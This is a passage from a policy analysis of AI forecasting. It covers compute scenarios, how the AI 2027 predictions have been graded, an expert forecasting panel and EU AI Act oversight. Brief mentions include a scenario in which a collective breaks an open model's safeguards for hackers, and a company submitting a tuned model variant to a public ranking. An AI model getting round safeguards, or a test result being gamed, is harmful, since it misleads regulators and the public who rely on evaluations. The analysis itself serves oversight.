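The team wrote that, for open models, it wanted to focus on misuse, but the rule as printed excludes futures with powerful open models and inadequate guardrails, where misuse is most likely. The mistake is probably in the write-up, because the final set includes Decentralised Mayhem, a scenario in which a research collective breaks an open model's safeguards and hackers use the resulting uncensored versions.

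Another rule removes futures in which AI has not automated research and nobody has solved alignment. Read literally, it would remove the Plateau, where nothing suggests that anybody has solved alignment. The team probably meant that alignment matters less in such futures, so it didn't need to consider both the solved and unsolved cases.

Correcting the last two rules in these ways would still leave 210 combinations, but a different set. A foresight unit could catch such errors by publishing the full list of remaining combinations, so that outsiders could check it against the final scenarios.

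### Why compute was left out

The team treated chip supply, the availability of training data and a Chinese move against Taiwan as upstream factors. It reasoned that chips matter mainly because a shortage would make automated AI research less likely. The organisation therefore did not sort its scenarios by compute, although it had proposed mapping capabilities and risks that way. The Centre for Future Generations' overview, *The future of AI*, sorts the scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how many developers share the lead. The authors acknowledge that they did not define these two dimensions precisely.

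The team estimated compute only after writing the stories, by choosing growth rates to match each one. The rates are close together. If they held for five years, the largest run in Take-off would use 5.4 times as much compute as the largest in the Plateau, compared with 98 times between the low and high running paths. The team also assumed that growth would slow every year, most sharply in the Plateau, which widens the gap.

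A good argument for this approach is that, since algorithms may matter nearly as much as chips, a variable such as automated research is closer to what policymakers care about. But the study doesn't show what would change if compute growth halved, and an official who sees chip orders falling cannot tell which of the five scenarios has become more likely. A background chapter by the Centre for Future Generations multiplies growth in compute by growth in efficiency to get a combined gain of 12- to 15-fold a year. The team could have built a compute-based version by varying these two factors separately.

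### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025 against events

In his 2024 briefing, Juijn correctly expected models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to appear before July 2025. xAI released Grok 3, trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025.

He was probably wrong that developers could release more than 100 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Nobody appears to have published a full count for the year, but Kumar and Manning's method gives about 32 new models on the middle path. Their estimate would reach 100 only if the largest run accounted for just 5% of all training compute, the bottom of the range Kumar and Manning considered.

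Juijn's likely mistake was to assume that the number of models above the threshold would grow in line with compute. Starting from ten in 2024, fourfold annual growth gives 160 in 2026. But developers spend much of the extra compute on making their largest models larger. In Kumar and Manning's method, a fourfold increase in the largest run adds only about nine models to the year's total. Juijn warned in a footnote that the number could be much smaller if developers concentrated on one very capable model a year. The difference matters for staffing. He imagined ten technical specialists at the AI Office overseeing 100 models, or ten each. With 32 new models, each specialist would oversee about three.

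Juijn also cited an Epoch AI estimate that developers could exhaust high-quality text during 2026. Developers don't publish what they train on, so it is unclear whether they have. But any shortage of text has not stopped progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising by about 14 points a year. Juijn had allowed for this, noting that developers were turning to images, video and artificial data.

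He also thought highly capable AI agents might arrive within a few years if progress continued. This forecast is harder to score because it didn't define "highly capable". By February 2026 the best model could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, which many people in 2024 would have called highly capable. Yet that autumn OpenAI's agents failed at about two-thirds of research tasks lasting four to eight hours.

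The 2025 study made the opposite kind of error. Even its slowest scenario implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the largest published estimate for that year. In the Plateau scenario, compute keeps growing into 2026 while investment dries up and AI capabilities stall. Events up to 2026 look more like the reverse. Investment boomed and capabilities kept rising, although the largest known training run had barely grown since Grok 3.

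### How AI 2027 has fared

Kokotajlo published an earlier forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* finds it remarkably accurate, though the blog's author also worked on *AI 2027*. But US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, well before he expected. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not happened.

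*AI 2027* made more precise predictions, and its authors have graded them twice. For each measure they estimated a pace, where 1 means events are moving as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. In the story, for example, the leading company's valuation rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI did not reach $500 billion until October, so the rise took six months instead of two, a pace of about a third.

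| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over other top US companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace of progress in February 2026 at about 65% of the scenario's. Compute was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. The group's best guess was that nobody had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, but it was very unsure.

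The overall figure depends on how much weight compute gets. Seven of the 15 predictions the authors graded were about compute. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and averaging by category gives about 65%. The authors preferred the lower figure because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute will achieve. For a foresight unit, separate figures for compute and capabilities are more useful than a combined one. If chips arrive on time and capabilities come late, a unit that slowed its whole scenario to 65% would make its compute forecast worse.

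In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. It also changed what was graded, so the higher estimate doesn't show that AI progress sped up. It dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and began to estimate AI's contribution to research separately for public and internal models.

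The comparison also depends on the baseline. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the authors, the grade for how much AI speeds up research was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup.

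Some political predictions have been less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring compute by mid-2026, but the authors concluded that this had not happened. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, though they wonder whether they chose a poor survey question to measure it.

### Indicators that can tell the paths apart

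A scenario can be tested if it includes a measurable quantity and a date. For the three compute paths, the most practical quantity is a leading developer's total compute. The table starts from OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and assumes that this total grows as fast as the largest training run. The ranges allow for the same percentage error as Epoch AI's 2025 estimate.

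| Path | End of 2026 (million H100-equivalents) | End of 2027 (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.4 (2.5–4.4) | 6.8 (5.0–8.8) |
| Middle | 5.1 (3.8–6.6) | 15 (11–20) |
| High | 8.5 (6.3–10.9) | 43 (31–55) |

The ranges of neighbouring paths still overlap at the end of 2026, so an estimate of 4 million would fit both the low and the middle path. They no longer overlap at the end of 2027, so a unit that publishes these paths should not expect to know which one a developer is on before early 2028.

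The unit would need another indicator for what the compute achieves. Suppose OpenAI has 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. On the middle path, the best models' 50% time horizon would then be about 167 hours if the four-month doubling time is right, and about 53 hours if the seven-month one is. A result near 53 hours would mean that the unit had the right compute path but overestimated what models could do with that compute. Testers will need enough tasks of that length by then.

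The Centre for Future Generations' team chose RE-Bench as an indicator of this kind. A score of 1 on the benchmark represents a strong human solution, and the best score in 2024 was 0.75. In the Take-off scenario, the best score rises to 1.21 by the end of 2025, while in the slower scenarios it rises by only 0.05 to 0.1 a year. The gap is wide enough to tell the scenarios apart, but the benchmark has just seven tasks, so an unusually good result on one can distort the total.

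An indicator is no help if people disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people may expect the same benchmark scores, but one may expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. A high score would not settle that disagreement. Before a unit adopts an indicator, it should ask supporters of each scenario what result would change their minds.

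A forecast's conditions need to be stated as carefully as its dates. *AI 2027* now makes its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If a government halted large training runs for a year, a late milestone would not count against the forecast. That is reasonable, but the condition would have to specify in advance how severe a slowdown must be to void a forecast, or any miss could be excused.

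A unit also needs a rule for retiring scenarios. It could drop a compute path once a leading developer's total falls outside the path's range in two consecutive half-yearly estimates. Under a similar rule for investment and capabilities, it would have retired the published version of the Plateau during 2026, although a plateau could still begin later. The unit should keep retired forecasts on record and include them in its overall score, so that it cannot improve the score by dropping forecasts that missed.

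Some entries will have no indicator. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that, until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned. An entry like that can stay on the map if the unit labels it untestable and names the kind of incident that would count against it.

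## What academics and civil society can contribute

A foresight unit that evaluates its own scenarios has a reason to be lenient with them. Outside organisations, most of them nonprofits, already do five jobs needed to map AI capabilities and risks: they measure compute, test models, collect forecasts, check other people's forecasting models and ask the public which harms matter to them.

### Measuring compute and testing models

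Most of the figures behind the three running paths come from Epoch AI, which pieces them together from media reports, chip sales and data on individual sites. Other researchers build on this work. Kumar and Manning, for example, used Epoch's database of notable models to forecast how many models a legal threshold would cover. Epoch also found that final training runs take less than half of R&D compute, which suggests that Dean gave training too large a share.

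Sarma and colleagues at RAND rate compute trends among the most robust signals in AI forecasting, and predictions of specific dates among the least robust. But many forecasts depend on one organisation's data, so an error in that data spreads to all of them, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. A foresight unit should pay a second team to estimate at least one developer's total compute from other evidence, such as electricity use.

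METR's tests have given forecasters a common measure, the time horizon, which Whitfill and colleagues, the AI Futures Project and the expert panel described below all use. METR also ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. Sarma and colleagues report that the developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is a good reason to distrust staff surveys such as Anthropic's.

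Companies' own test results need checking too. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and entered it in a public chatbot ranking. That version differed substantially from the model Meta released.

### An expert panel on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and planned to run it for about three years. The table shows the membership FRI reported at launch.

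| Group | Members | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy | 119 | Includes staff of RAND, Brookings, GovAI, AI Now and Epoch AI |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Very accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments |
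| General public | 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in earlier studies, weighted to match the US population |

Every month the panel gets a set of questions on one theme, such as robotics or security. For most quantities, panellists give a range of values with probabilities, so an expert might put the median at $20 million and the chance of a value below $13 million at 25%. They also explain their reasoning, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three rounds. The institute repeats some questions later to see whether views have changed.

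*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. For example, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. A map that showed only the median forecast would hide this range of views.

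The table below gives some of the panel's forecasts from April to June 2026, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panellists agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 80% | 80% |
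| Year in which this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance that AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| Chance that the US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |

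The AGI dates are late partly because the definition is demanding. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

### Forecasts for different scenarios

The panel's work on risk is the closest existing example of the map Juijn proposed. The Forecasting Research Institute described two possible worlds in 2030, one in which AI is a capable assistant and another in which it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. It asked the panel to estimate the same risks in each, including the risk of a catastrophe, defined as an AI-related event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

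| Outcome (median expert) | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute describes the difference in catastrophic risk as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold.

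These forecasts do not isolate the effect of AI, so a unit that read the whole difference between the scenarios as harm from faster AI could overstate that harm. The median forecast for 2026 was 24% higher in the rapid scenario, even though the panel answered in May and June 2026 and AI progress in 2029 cannot affect fraud in 2026. Panellists probably took rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already advancing quickly.

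The scenarios also describe what AI can do, but not how much compute is available. To connect them to the running paths, a unit would have to ask panellists how likely each scenario is on each path. Suppose, for illustration, that panellists gave rapid progress a 10% chance on the low path and 40% on the high path, with slow progress as the only alternative. Weighting the 2031 losses by these probabilities gives about $48 billion on the low path and $56 billion on the high path. The gap is 15%, compared with 52% between the two scenarios, because a compute path only changes the odds of each scenario.

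### Where results outran the panel

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 then matched the 2030 forecast with a score of 33%. OpenAI had released it on 11 December, nine days before the survey closed.

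The miss was smaller than it looks because the test set had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means five correct answers, and 14% means about two. According to a note below the institute's article, earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

Most of the rise that the panel expected in the 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 also appeared within three weeks of the survey's opening. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

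The longer forecast is harder to defend. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's original trend, while a rise from 3.4 to eight hours by the end of 2030 implies a doubling only about every three years. The two medians may come from different people, but together they imply a sharp slowdown that had not begun when the panel answered.

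FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, is a third example. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 23% of experts expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

Experts made similar mistakes before the panel existed. The Forecasting Research Institute had found that specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues describe a separate forecasting experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters did not.

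The panel may also underestimate compute growth. Its median forecast is that the world's largest data centres will have 92 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Capacity would then grow 1.17-fold a year. With Epoch AI's figure for efficiency gains, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, which is slower than in the low path. Europe 2031 forecasts 370 gigawatts for AI alone in 2031. The two figures count different sets of data centres, but this seems unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

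### How far to rely on expert judgement

For benchmarks and time horizons, a unit should start from the measured trend and ask experts why it might change. Experts' median forecasts have repeatedly been too low, but that does not make the most aggressive forecasts right. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. Two months after that deadline, the best model failed half of METR's 12-hour software tasks.

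Forecasters of harm often have no trend to extrapolate. The panel's record on benchmarks is weak evidence of its accuracy on catastrophes, and Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. A unit can still use expert estimates of harm if it publishes the spread of estimates and gives more weight to the difference between scenarios than to the level of harm estimated for either one. It should also score individual panellists on questions that resolve within a year, then check whether the most accurate ones expect different harms from the rest.

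AI systems can now provide a cheap second opinion on forecasts. One of them won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The same month, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several language models estimate catastrophic risks. But a compute map consists almost entirely of conditional forecasts, such as how likely a harm is if compute triples every year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

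### Checking other people's models

The panel has benefited from outside scrutiny. The institute first announced that the average expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), pointed out that the survey had instead asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events.

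A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, and would then answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the wording in its report, partly thanks to a blogger who writes as titotal. Critics could find the mistake because the institute had published the questions in full.

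In June 2025, titotal had also published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. One objection was to a version in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about four. Even infinitely many doublings take a total of 5/0.1, or 50 months. The model would therefore predict unlimited horizons in just over four years whether AI started with one-minute or one-hour tasks, so evidence about current systems would have little effect on the date. Lifland, a co-author, replied publicly, accepted some criticisms and revised the model.

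The forecast dates have since moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI moved from around 2027 to around 2030 in late 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the dates only slightly but expressed more confidence because the model and evidence had improved. The critics' clearest effect was on the model, since new AI systems appeared throughout this period and nobody can say how much of any shift in the dates was due to the critics.

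This work still depends largely on volunteers. Sarma and colleagues want research funders to pay for it, and they recommend four kinds of check. Independent teams would rebuild influential models and vary their main assumptions. Others would build competing models with a different structure. Red teams would look for conditions under which a forecast fails. A shared record would list the assumptions behind each model so that readers could see why two forecasts differ. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and to compare old predictions with what happened.

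Experts have made some of these proposals before. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues invited 32 experts to set priorities for the field, and 15 took part. The highest-rated topics included how to validate forecasts before they fully resolve and how to make them useful for decisions.

The RAND report has an independence problem of its own. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies whose futures it discusses, drafted most of the text under human direction and review. The reviewers had to correct invented citations, outdated facts and overstated claims. This doesn't discredit the recommendations, which rest on published work that anyone can check, but the models could share blind spots that reviewers would not notice.

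### Harms and values that specialists miss

The first four jobs help a unit estimate the harms it has already listed. To find others, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) asked 106 people in the US to write short stories about the future effects of personal chatbots. Participants read a description of what chatbots could and could not do, then wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters. Each story needed a setting, a cast and a plot that led to a good or bad effect, and participants explained why that effect mattered to them. The researchers banned AI assistance, disabled pasting and paid a $2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories.

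The method produced a list of effects linked to the values behind them. The researchers found that people with different backgrounds and attitudes to AI anticipated different effects. They kept effects that only a few people mentioned, since these may matter a lot to a small group. They also cite surveys in which people on low incomes and members of ethnic minorities, who may be among the worst affected, were the least likely to engage with AI. An open invitation to comment would probably miss these people, so a unit would have to recruit them.

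A hundred stories can add a harm to the map for others to investigate, but they cannot show how common or likely it is. A citizens' panel could then help decide how much weight each harm deserves. Organisers usually choose the panel's members by lot so that they resemble the population, then brief them and give them time to deliberate.

Surveys can point to harms that hacking tests and biology exams would not reveal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, about two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The survey also found that 58% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 37% of the public.

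Civil society groups can also examine the effects of building the compute. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study of publicly funded compute based on two roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. The study found that most schemes mainly serve researchers, and that poorly designed ones could strengthen the companies that already dominate AI and add to the environmental damage from data centres. It recommended that governments insulate their compute plans from industry lobbying.

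### The case for outsiders and its weak points

One reason to involve outsiders is their independence. An AI company gains from a high test score or a low estimate of risk, and an outside tester should not. But outside testers still need funding, and it can come from an AI company. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, as Sarma and colleagues recount. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

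Charitable funding creates a different dependence, because the funder can decide which questions researchers can study. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, from a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. There is no sign that the funder influenced the forecasts themselves. The grant is about $535,000 a year, roughly a third more than the $400,000 that Juijn says large AI companies pay for one technical specialist. A public body could afford to fund such a panel for several years, without conditions on the results.

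Outsiders could also improve a map because they make different mistakes, which partly cancel when someone averages their answers. If n forecasters have typical error σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then:

error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors of 339 experts were unrelated, their average would be off by about 5% of one expert's typical error. That figure would rise to 71% if the correlation between their errors were 0.5, and inviting thousands more experts would barely reduce it. The panel's misses on benchmarks all went in the same direction, which suggests its errors are related. Mixing professions may not help much either. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared its four groups of experts, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. A unit should therefore look for people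 who reason differently from one another, such as one group that extrapolates trends and another that studies why organisations fail to adopt technology.

Nurses, network engineers and others who keep hospitals or power grids running have local knowledge that most AI researchers lack, but the panel has no separate group for them. They can explain what happens when a system fails, though they may know no better than anyone else what AI will do in 2030. A unit should describe an AI capability to them and ask what its consequences would be.

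Access is a harder problem because outsiders rarely see an AI company's compute figures or unreleased models, and even METR could not publish most of its best evidence from Anthropic. Some material should stay private anyway. A public account of which laboratory step stops most would-be bioterrorists could help one of them get past it. A small vetted group could examine such details, publish a probability range, and list what it withheld and why. Readers would have to trust that group, so its members should not all depend on the same funder.

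The last reason for involving the public is legitimacy. People who will bear a risk have a claim to help decide how much of it is acceptable, and a good forecasting record does not replace that claim. But an authority can consult the public and then carry on with its original plan. To guard against this, a unit could promise in advance to answer every recommendation publicly, saying what it changed or why it changed nothing.

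Even a well-run consultation can come too late, because starting from compute already draws attention to certain harms. A unit that asks what a model trained with 10^28 FLOP might do will think first of cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is less likely to think of loneliness, a data centre's use of local water or the small-model fraud that Puri studied. These harms depend more on how many people use AI, where companies build and what criminals already own. Compute paths can still be useful, but the unit should collect a list of harms before it shows anyone the paths, then ask which of those harms would change from one path to another.

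### One scenario from start to finish

The table shows how a unit could divide the work on the middle path, with its threefold growth a year.

| Step | Who does it | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect harms | Hospital staff, unions, consumer bodies and a citizens' panel | A list of harms and reasons why they matter, drawn up before anyone sees the path |
| 2. Set the path | The unit and two independent teams that measure compute | A leading developer's total compute: 11 to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 |
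| 3. Estimate capabilities | Outside testers, such as METR | Month-long software tasks at 50% reliability between December 2027 and May 2029, and a list of tasks on which models still fail |
| 4. Estimate risks | Risk modellers, people who run the affected services and a forecasting panel | A likelihood and severity for each harm, with the spread of answers |
| 5. Look for faults | Academics who took no part in steps 2 to 4 | Errors, rival assumptions and the assumption that changes the result most |
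| 6. Publish | The unit | The map, the criticisms, its replies and a date for the next check |

For the hospital break-in from the risk models, for example, nurses might report in the first step that a network failure is most dangerous when it cuts off test results. Technicians might report that updates wait months for a quiet weekend. Testers would then estimate when AI could carry out the whole attack. The panel would estimate the chance that such an attack closes an emergency department for a week, both if updates still take months and if they take days. If the academics in step 5 found that the speed of updates mattered more than when AI gains the capability, the unit would put faster updates at the top of the entry.

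The citizens' panel would meet again before publication to compare this harm with others on the list, including those that compute barely affects. It would judge how much each harm matters, and the forecasters would estimate how likely it is. The unit would publish both assessments so readers could see whether a harm ranked highly because it was likely or because the panel thought it mattered most.

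All of this has to happen quickly because, if time horizons double every four months, models will be able to do tasks eight times as long by the end of a year-long mapping project. The unit could sign contracts with testers and forecasters in advance, reuse the list of harms from round to round and aim to finish each round within four months. Recruiting and briefing a citizens' panel takes longer, so the same members could serve for several rounds.

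## How public bodies have organised the work

The EU already has many of the parts needed for this kind of mapping. By November 2026, the European Commission had an AI Office with more than 125 staff, a panel of 60 independent experts, a forum for companies and civil society, and a voluntary code under which AI companies forecast their own progress. None of these bodies appears to have the task Juijn proposed in 2024 of setting out compute scenarios and mapping the capabilities and risks of each. The EU has instead divided the work and expects only the companies to make forecasts.

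### The 10^25 FLOP presumption

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The legal definition is mainly about capability, since the risk has to be specific to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Regulators would struggle to judge that for every new model, so the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

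A company can contest the presumption. If it used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that was no better than free ones, it could argue that the extra duties should not apply. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. For models that underlie AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore qualify if it could run a company's software unsupervised for a day.

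The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models thought the threshold would soon cover too much. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be affected, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the rules from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Both numbers could be right, but 15 providers would then have an average of 11 models each, many of them well behind the frontier. Even on the low compute path, the largest training run of 2030 uses 1,600 times the threshold.

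The drafters suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, add thresholds based on capability, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. Compute scenarios would help with the first remedy, because they show how long a new threshold would last. The other three depend on evidence about what models can do.

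### Forecasts by AI companies

The drafters' rules form the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is not legally binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act until formal standards are ready. A company that hasn't signed must show compliance another way and has not committed to any of the forecasts below.

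Under Measure 1.1 of the chapter, each company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. Companies define the tiers themselves in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

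OpenAI's cybersecurity levels show how this would work if OpenAI used them as its tiers. When it first treated a model as High, it would have had to estimate when a model would reach Critical. That happened about seven months later. If Critical is the top level, OpenAI would then have had to define a new one, because the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached.

Measure 3.1 is about trends outside any one model. It requires companies to gather information relevant to each risk. One method the Code lists is forecasting general trends in algorithmic efficiency, compute use, data availability and energy use, which are most of the inputs to a compute scenario. The listed methods are only examples, so a company could review the literature and past incidents instead of forecasting compute.

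Neither measure requires forecasts for different compute paths. For example, a company might write that it expects to pass its next cyber tier in late 2027, assuming its compute triples every year. The Future of Life Institute's edition also includes a measure on "systemic risk scenarios", but these describe how a particular harm could come about, so they are closer to risk models than to compute scenarios. The AI Office could produce something much closer to Juijn's map by asking each company for a second date that assumes its compute grows half as fast as planned. The difference between the two dates would show how much the company thinks its progress depends on compute.

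### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies that have signed the Code meet the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce. On 27 March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the topic of forecasting to the taskforce, and members discussed whether companies should submit pooled, anonymous forecasts twice a year.

Pooling forecasts appeals to companies because a precise date for the next risk tier could reveal their product plans. But a pooled average is easy to misread. Suppose five companies each estimate a 20% chance that they will pass a certain tier within a year. The average is 20%, but if their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, it could be as low as 20%. A government preparing for a new kind of cyberattack needs to know when the first company will pass the tier, so a pooled forecast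 should estimate that as well as the average.

The companies would also have to forecast the same thing. One company's second tier may be equivalent to another's third, and an average of dates for different tiers has no clear meaning. The companies would avoid this problem by answering a shared question, such as when a model will complete every stage of a particular simulated attack.

Twice a year may not be often enough. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in the six months between rounds, and OpenAI went from High to Critical in little more than six months. The Code otherwise requires companies to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if a model's capabilities change materially.

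By late November the AI Office did not appear to have announced a decision on the idea. The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, dealt with other subjects, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary by a civil society project. The AI Office explained how data on the use of released models can help companies assess risk. It also discussed clauses that let a company advance its models because a competitor has released an unsafe one, and said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

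### Where academia and civil society come in

Academics and civil society groups have no forecasting role under the Code. They can supply evidence through expert panels, surveys and community consultations, which are among the methods listed in Measure 3.1. They can also test models, because companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. But the company chooses which outsiders to consult and decides what to do with their answers.

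Companies can see their own compute orders and unreleased models, so their staff are probably the best source for six-month forecasts of when the company will pass its next tier. They are a less obvious choice for estimating how much harm would follow, or for forecasting the whole industry to 2030.

Companies also have reasons to skew their estimates. A late date avoids attention from regulators, while an early one may impress investors. Anonymity weakens both motives, but it also stops the public from learning which companies forecast well. The AI Office could track their accuracy privately, because companies must give it their full frameworks, including these estimates, without redactions.

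### The missing foresight unit

The Code's drafters made a proposal similar to Juijn's in 2025, apparently from their own experience. After nine months of working with the AI Office, they wrote that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier" because the Office's staff constantly had urgent deadlines. They wanted a foresight unit whose members had a strong record of technical work on frontier AI. Their proposal gives outsiders no role and does not mention compute scenarios.

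The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the AI Office's six units and two advisers as of May 2026, and none is dedicated to mapping AI capabilities and risks under different compute scenarios. The units cover research and robotics, regulation, safety, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and health. The closest match is the innovation and policy coordination unit, whose work includes "monitoring trends and investment", according to EUbusiness. That unit also oversees the EU's AI strategy and encourages businesses to use AI, so it may follow trends in adoption more than trends in the largest training runs.

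The Commission also plans an AI Observatory to track AI trends and assess their impact in particular sectors. It will be closely connected to the Apply AI Alliance, a forum for getting AI into use. Data from the observatory on how quickly hospitals adopt AI, for example, would improve the social side of a foresight unit's scenarios, but it will not show what a model trained with 10^28 FLOP could do.

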